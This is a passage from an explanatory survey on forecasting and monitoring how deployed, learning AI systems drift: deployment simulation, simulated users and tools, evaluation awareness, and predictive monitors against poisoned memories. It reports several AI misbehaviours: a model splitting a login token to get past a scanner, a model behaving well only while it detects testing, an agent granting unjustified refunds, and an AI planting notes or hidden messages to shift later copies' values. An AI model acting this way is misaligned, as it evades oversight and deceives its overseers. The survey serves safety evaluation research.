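A / B measures the effect of using old conversations, and B / R measures the effect of an unrealistic environment. The two effects can also be in opposite directions and hide each other.

Differences between the simulated environment and the real one caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic environment, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves users.

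This is encouraging for a new version of a familiar chatbot, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products that people probably used in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

They also found that, for a typical category, rates varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the standing instructions may explain part of this. Whatever the cause, a forecast that is good for the first weeks after release may be poor for month six, even if the model itself has not changed.

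### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or edit files, and those files have changed by the time of the test. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, originally run with GPT-5.4, and simulated GPT-5.5 in its place. The imitator could see:

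- the original session, so that it could return the same result to the same command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- network services, but only to read from them.

A GPT-5.4 judge then compared a real ending and a simulated ending of the same session and tried to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of it, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from a judge that cannot tell the two apart. A stronger judge might still see a difference.

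The original session also helps less when the new model acts differently from the recorded one, because the record then has no responses to its requests. A learning agent would probably depart from the record more often as its behaviour changed. After 100 sessions, it might be working on a codebase that it had largely written itself, for which no original session exists.

### Repeating the test with public conversations

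Outside evaluators cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. They regenerated the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat simulation also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

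*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models and 19 categories. The correlation between the simulated and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. In six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. Larger errors are expected there because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

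An outsider can therefore use WildChat to roughly estimate which failures are common in ordinary chat. It would not help much with an agent that has memory, because it contains almost no long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll call for public datasets with tool use and many sessions.

### What a single reply leaves out

Deployment Simulation gives the candidate model an old conversation, samples one reply and stops. The reply does not enter a memory, change the model's weights or influence the next message. The simulation therefore leaves out the feedback between outputs and later inputs that Pacchiardi and colleagues regard as the harder case.

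The earlier replies in the prefix also come from the old model. If the old version of CodeBot agreed to a request in the third message that the new version would have refused, the simulation tests the new version in a conversation it would not have had.

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues did not find that simulating several turns made their estimates meaningfully better. They give no figures, but the finding is plausible for a model that does not learn between sessions. They sampled user messages from all points in real conversations, so the prefixes already included late turns. Simulating further turns would have meant replacing real users' messages with invented ones, which might have cancelled out any gain from including the model's own history.

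There is little reason to expect the same for systems with memory. A representative sample of conversations covers what a frozen model will do, but a system with memory starts each session from a state that its earlier sessions produced. If its rate of misbehaviour began at 10 in 100,000 and rose by 2% after each session, after 200 sessions it would be

10 × 1.02²⁰⁰ ≈ 525 in 100,000.

A simulation from an empty memory would still forecast 10. The customer-service agent that learned to give unjustified refunds is a real example, since it seemed safe for 60 rounds before it failed. A test of isolated replies would also miss anything a system learns by carrying experience from one problem to the next, as in the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues.

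OpenAI's method suits a shared model like Composer better than a system with private memories, because the developer has very recent conversations to replay with each update. To test private memories, evaluators would have to supply the history as well as the next message.

### Whether evaluators can build a realistic memory

Evaluators could supply that history by filling a synthetic memory bank with months of invented notes and testing the system with those notes in place. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that this may miss the most worrying changes even if the synthetic bank is as large as a real one. A real bank is the result of a long selection process in which the system chooses which notes to write, reuses some of them, and writes new notes as a result. Matching the bank's size does not reproduce that process.

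Mallen imagines an AI that occasionally dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. In most sessions it does nothing important about it, but once in a while it leaves a note to make later copies care more, and some of those copies strengthen the note. Testing before release might never produce the first note. If one session in ten million produced such a note, a simulation of 100,000 sessions would have about a 1% chance of including one, while a billion sessions after release would produce about 100.

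Mallen calls the risk speculative because there are no clear examples of it yet. But the argument about selection also applies to less dramatic changes, such as the refund habit. Someone writing a synthetic memory for that agent would have had to think of the habit to include it.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* accepts this argument and adds that even adequate synthetic memories would make testing more expensive. It also suggests that ordinary tests without a simulated history may be good enough if the system's memories are text and it cannot move arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested.

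Storing memories as text should also make a system's history easier to imitate. An evaluator can read real memories from an earlier product, write similar ones, and change a single note to see what difference it makes. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends memories that an agent writes through explicit tool calls and that people can edit, which would make this even easier. None of this is possible when memories are stored as numerical states that nobody can read.

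People can read the notes in an agent's memory without being able to predict their effect. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, each memory described a harmless task, but together the memories made agents carry out more harmful tasks. A reviewer who approved every note would have missed the danger. Mallen adds that even plain text might carry a hidden message from one copy of an AI to another.

Synthetic memories can show what happens once a bad lesson exists, but not how often one will arise. Shao and colleagues used them this way when they gave models handwritten records of actions that had earned good ratings. Evaluators could also plant one undesirable note in a shared memory and count how many later sessions repeat it. If later sessions usually stop repeating it, evaluators have less reason to worry about the rare session that writes such a note.

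When a developer with an existing product has a new model to test, some users will already have months of saved memories. With their permission, the developer could also replay conversations through the new model with those memories attached. The memories would come from real use, but the old model would have written them. The replays would therefore be good evidence about the new model's first weeks, and weaker evidence about the memories it would later write itself.

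### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

A sandbox that runs for months needs someone to talk to the system, and that will usually be another AI model. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how well such models imitate people. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent helps customers with flights and shop orders. They had 451 people play the customers, who are usually simulated, in 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 AI simulators.

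They compared how people and simulators wrote, how much information they gave at once, how they asked for clarification and how they reacted to mistakes. For each feature, such as how often users complain, they calculated

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulator's value and H is the human value. If people complained in 20% of conversations and a simulator in 5%, the similarity would be 40. The overall score averages four such measures with two others, which cover whether the agent succeeds as often as it does with people and whether the simulator rates it as people do.

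The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative and too similar to each other. They gave all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, and four models trained specifically to do so scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

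This matters more in a sandbox than in an ordinary test because the system learns from its users' reactions. CodeBot's refusals weakened because real users pushed back against them. Simulated users who seldom object would put less pressure on those refusals, so the sandbox would make CodeBot look too stable. Simulated users also gave ratings that were too high, with GPT-5.1 overrating how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale. If CodeBot learned from ratings like these, the sandbox might reinforce bad habits that real users would have punished. The sandbox could therefore understate or overstate how much CodeBot's behaviour would worsen after release, and evaluators could not correct for this by adding a fixed margin of safety.

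The human participants in this comparison were also imperfect stand-ins for real customers. They were paid to play the role from written instructions, and people with their own money at stake may be less patient.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Compared with tests on people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, tests with simulated users overstated the agent's success rate on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Simulated users were least like real users who speak African American Vernacular English or Indian English, so a sandbox built on them would be least informative about how the system changes when it is used by these speakers.

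Long simulations may make the problem worse. According to *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), models that play a user from written instructions have trouble keeping to the goals and personality they are given. Over 200 sandbox sessions, a model playing a security tester could gradually start acting like a generic polite customer. If CodeBot's behaviour then changed, evaluators would have to work out whether its experience or the change in the simulated user had caused it.

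Evaluators have to choose between recorded messages, which cannot react to the system, and simulated users, which react differently from real people. A sensible compromise would be to start each trajectory from real conversations and check the simulated users against a small group of volunteers who use the system for several weeks.

### Whether the system can tell it is being tested

A system that recognises a simulation might behave better in it than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure signs that GPT-5.2 recognised simulations. They asked separate copies of the model to classify conversations as real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how others will oversee or grade it.

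| Sign of recognition | Real use | Deployment Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The simulated conversations looked almost exactly like real ones by the first measure, and the other two rates were within a factor of 2.6. Traditional tests were recognisable by obvious features, such as exam-style questions. In some of the real conversations that the model classified as tests, users were trying out what it could do or asking for help with schoolwork.

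A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. The model classified nearly every conversation in one literature test as an evaluation, yet its reasoning there never mentioned being evaluated or graded. In another test, where it could sabotage a safety evaluation, 96% of its reasoning contained metagaming. Graders also judged that metagaming affected its decisions far more in alignment tests than in real use. These measures depend on a model writing down what it is thinking, so a model that hid its intentions could pass them.

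The low rates for Deployment Simulation come from one reply to a real person's message. A trajectory sandbox would have simulated users, imitated tools and perhaps invented memories, and each of these could give it away. It would also provide many more chances to notice. If each session had a 1% chance of revealing the simulation, the chance of at least one revealing session in 200 would be

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

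If a frozen model discovered it was being tested, the discovery would affect only that session, but a system with memory could write it down and treat every later session as a test. It might then follow its safety rules closely until release, and evaluators would see its behaviour stay stable in a way it never would with ordinary users. Williams and colleagues did not test anything like this, so their rates don't show how likely it is.

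Evaluators can avoid some of the clues. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends "silent monitoring", in which records of the system's actions leave through a one-way channel and the monitor's findings are kept out of any storage the system can read.

Even with silent monitoring, a system can recognise the test items. An instance of CodeBot could go through 200 realistic sessions and become less likely to refuse harmful requests with each one, yet the copy used for testing could refuse every item in a standard set of malware requests because it recognises the format. Evaluators could reduce this risk by hiding the test items in ordinary work. For example, they could take a real conversation in which a programmer makes a questionable request, add the copy's accumulated memory, and have the copy write the next reply.

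## Monitors that forecast how a deployed system will develop

A sandbox might show that 1% of CodeBot instances start writing malware after six months, but not which users have those instances. To identify such instances, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a second tool, the predictive monitor, which forecasts a deployed system's later behavioural profile from its current state and the inputs it is likely to receive. The forecast can cover the whole profile or one part, such as the chance that CodeBot will refuse fewer than 90% of malware requests after another 20 sessions.

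Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the sandbox to matter most for benign drift, with the monitor giving an early warning about particular instances. For adversarial steering, they expect the monitor to matter more, because an attacker sends inputs that a sample of ordinary use would rarely contain. Nobody seems to have built a monitor that does all this. The existing components forecast much less, over much shorter periods.

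### How it differs from other monitors

| Monitor | What it examines | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | One reply | Whether the reply contains harmful content |
| Reasoning monitor | The model's chain of thought | Whether the reasoning reveals a harmful plan |
| Action-sequence monitor | Everything an agent has done so far in a task | Whether the steps add up to something forbidden |
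| Drift detector | The current system and an earlier reference | How far the system has already moved |
| Predictive monitor | The current state and likely inputs | How the system will probably behave later |

The action-sequence monitor is the easiest to confuse with a predictive one, because developers also call its use trajectory monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor the company built after an internal model got around its restrictions. A scanner had blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. Each step could look acceptable alone. The new monitor reviews the whole sequence, and can pause the session and alert the user. It checks whether the agent is breaking a rule during the current job, but does not forecast later changes in behaviour,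 such as whether a note saved today will weaken the agent's refusals next month.

Drift detectors measure change that has already happened. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) measures drift by turning an agent's memory and a trusted reference record into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculating the distance between them. A small distance is only weak evidence that the agent's behaviour will stay the same. One new sentence saying that users who object to refusals are usually security professionals would barely change the overall meaning of a long memory, but it could change many of the agent's replies.

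An operator could turn a drift detector into a crude forecaster by extending the trend. If CodeBot's refusal rate has fallen by one percentage point a week, the operator would forecast the same weekly fall in future. Any predictive monitor should beat this baseline. It would have failed for the customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds, because that agent's safety collapsed with no earlier decline.

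### Training and scoring a monitor

Pacchiardi and colleagues treat forecasting as ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The examples are records from the sandbox, each containing a state, the inputs that followed and the profile that evaluators later measured. One record for CodeBot might contain its memory after session 40, the user's messages in sessions 41 to 60, and its refusal rate in a probe after session 60, which gives a horizon of 20 sessions. The monitor has to predict the scores but does not have to model how the state changes internally.

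One trajectory produces many records. If evaluators test an instance at release and at ten later points, they can pair each point with every later one, which gives

11 × 10 / 2 = 55 records.

The 300 trajectories in the earlier sandbox example would give 16,500 records, but records from the same trajectory are not independent. If evaluators set aside random records for testing, the monitor will have trained on other records from the same instances. It could then score well by matching an instance's notes to that instance's outcome in the training data. Evaluators should therefore set aside whole trajectories, perhaps 60 of the 300. Instances that followed the same script should all go on the same side of the split.

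The forecasts should be calibrated. Of 1,000 instances given a 10% chance of developing a harmful profile, about 100 should develop one. But calibration alone doesn't make a monitor useful. If 1% of all instances go wrong, a monitor that forecasts 1% for every instance is calibrated but doesn't help the operator choose which ones to check. Evaluators also need to measure whether the instances that go wrong received higher forecasts than the others.

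When a problem is rare, a monitor has few examples to learn from. If 1% of trajectories are bad, 300 trajectories would contain about three bad ones, and there is a 55% chance that the 60 set aside would contain none. Evaluators could add trajectories in which they steer the system towards harm, and correct for the extra cases when they calculate probabilities. But the monitor would then learn mostly from failures that its developers already knew how to produce.

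### A formula for change within a context

The demonstration that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite is much simpler than a full monitor. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how a model's answers change as its context fills with examples of a persona. Each example was a question about whether the model would make a certain statement, followed by the yes-or-no answer that fitted the persona. Three of the five main personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic. The researchers put up to 128 examples in the context, then asked a new question and measured how likely the model was to answer as the persona would.

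They treat the examples as evidence that gradually persuades the model to adopt the persona. If p is the probability of an answer in character, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which are zero when p is 50%. Their formula is

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples. The prior term b represents the model's tendency before it sees any examples, and γ sets the strength of the evidence. The exponent makes each new example count for less than the one before, provided α is between 0 and 1.

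Take b = −6, γ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, which are invented values. The log-odds are then −6 + 0.6√N.

| Examples in context | Log-odds | Probability of an answer in character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| 25 | −3.0 | 5% |
| 49 | −1.8 | 14% |
| 81 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 144 | 1.2 | 77% |

The first 25 examples raise the probability by less than five percentage points, and the next 75 raise it by 45. Someone who saw only the model's answers would notice almost nothing at first and then a sudden change. The log-odds, however, move from the first example onwards and follow a smooth curve, so a forecaster who knew the curve could see the change coming. The probability reaches 50% when

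N = (−b / γ)^(1/(1−α)) = (6 / 0.6)² = 100.

Bigelow and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity directly, a technique called activation steering. They found a direction in that activity associated with the persona and pushed the activity along it with varying strength. In the formula, the push adds an amount proportional to its strength. A push that adds 1.5 would change the prior term above from −6 to −4.5, so the model would reach 50% after about 56 examples instead of 100.

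For each model and persona, the researchers fitted the formula to results from 25 context lengths and 29 steering strengths. They repeatedly left two or three neighbouring strengths out of the fit and predicted the results at those strengths. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98.

Most of the tests used models of about this size and yes-or-no questions about personas, but the formula also worked well in other settings. The correlation was 0.98 for a model with 70 billion weights and 0.96 for a task with three possible labels. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model already tended to show.

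A bigger limitation is that the researchers held out steering strengths, not context lengths. When they predicted the result for 128 examples at one strength, they had already fitted the formula to results for 128 examples at other strengths. A monitor has to predict results for longer contexts from shorter ones, which they did not try. The existing data would allow a first test of this, by fitting the formula to contexts of up to 32 examples and predicting the results for 64 and 128.

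Such a forecast could be sensitive to small errors. If γ were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the probability after 25 examples would be 2.9% instead of 4.7%. That is a difference of about two answers in 100 test questions, which chance could easily produce. But after 100 examples, the probability would be 27% instead of 50%. Bigelow and colleagues avoided this sampling noise by reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model. An evaluator can't do that so easily for a behaviour like writing working malware, which takes many words.

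A correlation of 0.98 also doesn't show that the forecasts are calibrated, since forecasts that were always ten percentage points too high could have a correlation of 1. The researchers fitted the formula to averages over 100 random sets of examples, so it describes a typical context rather than a particular user's.

All the examples in these contexts supported the persona, whereas real users provide examples both for and against it. The derivation of the formula suggests replacing N^(1−α) with (supporting examples − opposing examples) × N^(−α) for such mixtures. With 60 supporting and 40 opposing examples, the invented values give log-odds of −6 + 0.6 × 20 / 10 = −4.8, a probability of under 1%, compared with 50% when all 100 examples support the persona. Bigelow and colleagues did not test mixtures, which a monitor for ordinary conversations would need to handle correctly.

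### Why longer forecasts are harder

In these experiments the researchers supplied all the examples in advance, so the model's answers had no effect on the next example, but CodeBot's answers affect what its user asks next. A forecast for the next turn can take the next input as given, but a forecast for 20 sessions ahead must also predict how the user will react to replies CodeBot has not yet written.

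Suppose the same formula described CodeBot's memory, with each note about a user who successfully objected to a refusal counting as one example. If a monitor's forecast were based on one such note per session, it would put the chance of compliance at 5% after 25 sessions. But a user who gets help may come back with more risky requests. If CodeBot saves three notes per session, it will have 75 notes by then and a 31% chance of complying. The formula would be correct, but the forecast would still be badly wrong because it was based on too few notes per session.

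One response is to make forecasts conditional. The monitor could give one forecast for a user who keeps building websites and another for a user who moves into security testing. Evaluators can check each forecast against the cases where its condition held, but the operator still has to estimate how likely each condition is.

For the refund agent, a conditional forecast might have shown that a single high rating for an unjustified refund could lead the agent to keep granting such refunds. To forecast the collapse unconditionally, the monitor would have had to predict that a customer would make an unreasonable request, that the agent would grant it and that the customer would give the agent a high rating. Errors can also grow at each step, and in a chaotic system they would eventually make the forecast useless.

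### Forecasting the effect of a single memory

A monitor can avoid much of this difficulty by forecasting only to the end of the current task. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to forecast whether a memory that an agent has just retrieved will divert it from the task. In its example, an agent that books flights retrieves five memories. One of them looks routine but would lead the agent to send the payment details to an attacker. A filter that judged the memories by their wording would miss it and flag a harmless one that looks suspicious.

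To find which memory is responsible, the researchers return the agent to the same point in the task, rewrite one memory to remove any harmful instruction, and run both the original and altered versions to the end. They check for four effects: the agent's next action changes, an attack no longer succeeds, a rule violation disappears, or a task that had failed now succeeds. They repeat the comparison three times and take the majority result for each effect.

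Doing this for every memory during real use would be far too slow. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a model with 7 billion weights to predict the four effects from information available before the agent acts, including the user's request, the earlier steps and the retrieved memories. They split the data by action sequence, so no sequence appeared in both the training and test sets.

The table shows results for agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, with the monitor set to raise false alarms on 10% of harmless memories. The last column is derived from the other two.

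| Benchmark | Memories that cause drift | Share of those detected | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 67% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 73% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55% | 19% |

The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Opus 5 with worked examples in its prompt, detected 40% to 56% at the same false-alarm rate. Training on experimental results therefore helped, even though the trained model was probably much smaller.

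This is good evidence that a monitor can learn to forecast effects that are not obvious from a memory's wording. But the benchmarks contain memories that an attacker planted, and the forecast extends only to the end of the task. The method may also miss benign drift. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, agents became less safe when they retrieved several harmless memories together. If any one of four memories is enough to cause a change, rewriting them one at a time will make no difference, and the rewriting experiment will wrongly label all four as harmless.

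### Why most alarms may be false

In Pan and colleagues' benchmarks, between 3% and 11% of retrieved memories caused drift. Harmful drift across a whole population of assistants might be much rarer, which would make false alarms a more serious problem. Consider a million instances of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are going to develop a harmful profile within a month. A monitor that detects 90% of these and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest would flag

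1,000 × 0.9 = 900 instances correctly, and
999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 instances wrongly.

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, or about 8%, would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. If the monitor ran every day and its errors were independent from one day to the next, it would flag 26% of healthy instances at least once in 30 days.

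With these figures, resetting every flagged assistant would not be justified, but an operator could still use the monitor to decide which assistants to examine. A flagged instance is about 80 times as likely to have a real problem as one chosen at random. Testing each flagged instance on 1,000 items would take about 11 million runs, compared with a billion for the whole population. If one healthy instance in 850 failed that test by chance, as in the sandbox example, only about 12 of the 9,990 false alarms would remain.

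That second test detects only drift that has already happened. An instance that will go wrong next month may pass every test today, so a pass does not refute the forecast. The operator could copy each flagged instance and run the copy through 20 simulated sessions, but this would take about 218,000 sessions, over three times as many as the sandbox example used. Each run would also show only one way the instance could develop.

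### Flagging surprises

Some monitors look for departures from expected behaviour instead of forecasting a particular harm. Pacchiardi and colleagues want a predictive monitor to do this too, by warning the operator when a trajectory becomes harder to predict or looks like the work of an attacker. The warning could be useful even if the monitor cannot predict what will happen next, because the operator would know not to rely on its other forecasts.

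*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes a monitor based on this idea that has no access to the system's internals. The monitor predicts the next interaction, observes what happens and calculates a surprise score, −ln p, where p is the probability it had given to the kind of behaviour it observed. It then estimates whether the problem lies in the system's data, hardware or model, and chooses a remedy.

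In the paper's worked example, an assistant answers doctors' questions about combining medicines. The monitor assigns a 96% probability to a cautious answer, but the assistant confidently replies that no special review is needed and cites no source. The surprise score is −ln 0.04 ≈ 3.2, above the alarm threshold of 2.5. The monitor gives the data a risk rating of 0.98, turns off a poor-quality source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. It forecasts that the rating will then fall to 0.02.

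Banerjee and Raju chose these numbers to illustrate the method, which the paper supports with theorems instead of an experiment. The theorems depend on strong assumptions. For example, the proof that the risk ratings approach the true risks assumes that the monitor's estimates of the system's hidden state approach the true state. Meeting that condition would be much of the difficulty in practice.

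Surprise is also an imperfect sign of danger. If 4% of the assistant's normal answers are unusually confident, the monitor in the example will raise an alarm for one normal answer in 25. The monitor can also miss slow drift, because CENTRY keeps learning from the interactions it observes. A threshold of 2.5 corresponds to a probability of about 8%, so once the monitor assigns overconfident answers a probability above 8%, they will no longer trigger the alarm, although the assistant has become less safe. The separate risk ratings might still catch the change, but nobody has shown that they would. An operator could avoid this problem by keeping a second monitor that always compares the system with its released version.

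A monitor that flags unusual users might raise an alarm about a chemist with a legitimate but rare job, and miss a patient attacker who imitates a typical user and makes each request only slightly more dangerous than the last.

### Checking internal features

A monitor with access to a model's internals might detect a change before it affects behaviour. Barez, in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests checking whether the mechanisms behind a safe behaviour survive each update. If researchers knew which 50 features (patterns of internal activity) made CodeBot refuse malware requests, they could check those instead of trying thousands of prompts. The check might take little enough computing power to run on every batch of updates. It could also give an early warning, since a mechanism might weaken considerably while CodeBot still passed most tests.

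Barez says these tools do not yet exist. Current methods describe the features of a fixed model, and researchers have no mature way to track how a feature changes as the model learns. CodeBot might also develop a different mechanism for refusing. The old features could then weaken without CodeBot becoming less safe, and the check would raise a false alarm.

Bigelow and colleagues provide some evidence that internal activity can predict behaviour. Within a limited range, shifting a model's internal activity along a persona's direction changed the log-odds of an in-character answer in proportion to the size of the shift. But very large shifts made the answers close to random, and in one model, Phi-4-mini, shifts had no clear effect. A monitor based on such directions would need separate testing on each model.

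*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper the researchers cite, uses directions like these to monitor and control a model's character traits. An operator can apply the same approach to training data. Before an update, the operator could run the new examples through the model and measure how far they point away from refusing harmful requests. A large shift would be a reason to expect weaker refusals after the update, and the operator could inspect those examples first. This would be a forecast because it comes before the change, but it would cover only traits for which someone had already found a direction.

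For storage-based adaptation, the monitor would have to examine the model's activity while it handled requests with its real memories loaded, because behaviour can change while the weights stay the same. The coding agent studied by Shao and colleagues refused far fewer harmful requests after it collected strategies, even though its weights had not changed, so it must have used any refusal mechanism in those weights less often.

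### Access to private state

The best evidence about how an assistant will develop may be in its user's private notes. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents with no memories, neutral memories or biased memories. Biased memories made every tested model use its tools considerably worse, while neutral ones had little effect. A monitor that only counted an assistant's saved notes could not distinguish biased memories from neutral ones.

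Pan and colleagues also hid another part of the state, the record of the agent's earlier steps, and their monitor became less accurate on all three benchmarks. On AgentPoison, its average precision, a score that rewards ranking the harmful memories first, fell from 0.61 to 0.47. That is still much better than the 0.11 expected by chance, so a monitor with partial access may be worth having.

The privacy problem remains even when a monitor has no access to the system's internals. CENTRY reads everything the user sends and everything the system does, although it never reads the weights or the memory store. Long forecasts may be even more intrusive, because the monitor has to predict what each person will ask for next. To forecast whether a user will ask CodeBot for exploit code, the monitor would have to profile both the user and CodeBot.

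The provider could run the monitor automatically and show its staff only a risk score. Most users' notes would then stay private unless an alarm led someone to read them. In the base-rate example, 9,990 of the people whose notes staff reviewed would have an assistant that was not going to develop a harmful profile. The provider could reduce the intrusion by running a second automatic test after an alarm and asking for the user's permission before a person reads anything.

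The task is harder for outside auditors, who Barez argues would need continuing access to a learning system's training data, its current weights and the way it updates. For assistants with private memories, the equivalent would be access to millions of people's notes, which few users would accept. Auditors could instead check the monitor's accuracy on volunteers' assistants, although volunteers may use them differently from people who refuse.

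### When a monitor goes out of date

A predictive monitor is designed for a system that changes, but it can still become outdated. It learns from sandbox trajectories produced by one model, one way of saving memories and one set of simulated users. If the developer changes how CodeBot summarises its notes, the same notes and messages may lead to different behaviour, and the monitor's training records will be from the old version.

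Even the alarm threshold may not carry over to a new setting. When Pan and colleagues tested their monitor as a defence on three other benchmarks, they chose a separate threshold for each (0.033, 0.081 and 0.093). An operator who used the highest threshold where the lowest was appropriate would miss every harmful memory with a score between the two.

An operator can detect an outdated monitor by comparing its forecasts with what happens. If 20% of the instances that the monitor gave a 10% chance of going wrong do go wrong, it needs new training data. This comparison takes a day or two for a forecast of the next session, but six months for a six-month forecast, by which time the developer has probably changed the system again. Short forecasts are therefore easier to keep accurate, but their accuracy does not guarantee that the long ones are still reliable.

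### When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

When an operator acts on a correct warning and prevents the harm, the warning can later look like a false alarm. If the operator in the base-rate example clears the memory of every flagged instance, the 900 that were going to develop a harmful profile may never do so. The records will then show 10,890 alarms with no harmful profiles among them, and the only instances that go wrong will be the 100 that the monitor missed. If a developer retrained the monitor on these records, it would learn to classify the most dangerous states as safe.

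To measure the monitor's accuracy, the operator needs to know what would have happened without the intervention. The operator could leave a random sample of flagged instances alone and see how they develop. That might be acceptable if the monitor forecasts that an assistant will become long-winded, but not if the assistant is likely to help someone build a weapon.

A safer method is to copy a flagged instance before intervening and let the copy continue in a sandbox. Pan and colleagues' experiments do this on a small scale by continuing the same task with and without a change to one memory. The comparison would be less exact over several months, because a simulated user would have to replace the real one.

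The monitor could also forecast the effect of each possible response. Banerjee and Raju include the operator's action in their model, so CENTRY can predict a risk rating of 0.02 after it restricts the medical assistant's sources. For CodeBot, the monitor might forecast a 30% chance of a harmful profile if the operator does nothing, 10% if it deletes one note and 2% if it clears the whole memory. The operator could weigh the lower risk against what the user would lose. If the operator deletes the note, it can check only the 10% forecast against the real instance. Evidence for the other two has to come from copies or from similar instances that the operator treated differently.

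## When a system's development cannot be forecast

A monitor trained on sandbox records will work only if similar systems that receive similar inputs develop in similar ways. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that some learning systems may not, in which case even a well-built monitor would fail. They take two obstacles from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which studies anything whose next state depends on its present one. The first is sensitive dependence, which makes tiny differences grow until a forecast is useless. The second is multiple attractors, the different regions in which a system can settle, because a sandbox may reveal only some of them. Researchers have measured versions of both in language models, but not in a product that learns over months.

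### How fast small errors grow

Suppose two copies of CodeBot differ by a tiny amount d(0), then receive the same inputs. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which the difference between them grows per session:

λ = (1/t) ln(d(t) / d(0)),

where t is large and d(0) is small enough that the difference stays small. If λ is negative, the copies become more alike. If it is positive, they separate exponentially. Mathematicians call a system chaotic when it does this while staying within a limited range of states.

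A forecaster faces the same growth because any estimate of the current state is slightly wrong. If the initial error is δ and the largest tolerable error is Δ, the forecast is useful until δe^(λT) = Δ, which gives a horizon of

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose λ is 0.1 per session, the monitor measures CodeBot's refusal rate to within 0.001, and the operator can tolerate an error of 0.1. The horizon is then 10 × ln 100, or about 46 sessions.

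| Growth rate λ | Initial error δ | Horizon in sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 69 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 92 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 23 |

Measuring ten times more precisely adds only 23 sessions to the horizon, whereas halving λ doubles it. If CodeBot refuses about 95% of requests, a test of 1,000 items has a typical sampling error of 0.007, which gives a horizon of about 27 sessions. Evaluators would need 100,000 items to reduce that error tenfold.

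Unlike weather forecasters, evaluators can copy a system's memory and weights exactly. If computer rounding of about 10⁻¹⁶ were the only error, the same formula would give 345 sessions. But evaluators don't know what users will write, and each unexpected message adds a new error. The inputs may therefore limit long forecasts more than the measurement of the system's state does.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider exponential growth plausible because the operations that mix a context, manage a memory or update weights are complicated and non-linear. A yes-or-no decision can also magnify a small difference immediately. If CodeBot saves any note that it rates above 0.5 for usefulness, a copy that rates a note 0.501 will save it and a copy that rates it 0.499 will not. The problem remains when replies are random, since two copies can diverge even when they receive the same random draws.

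### Attractors that a sandbox never finds

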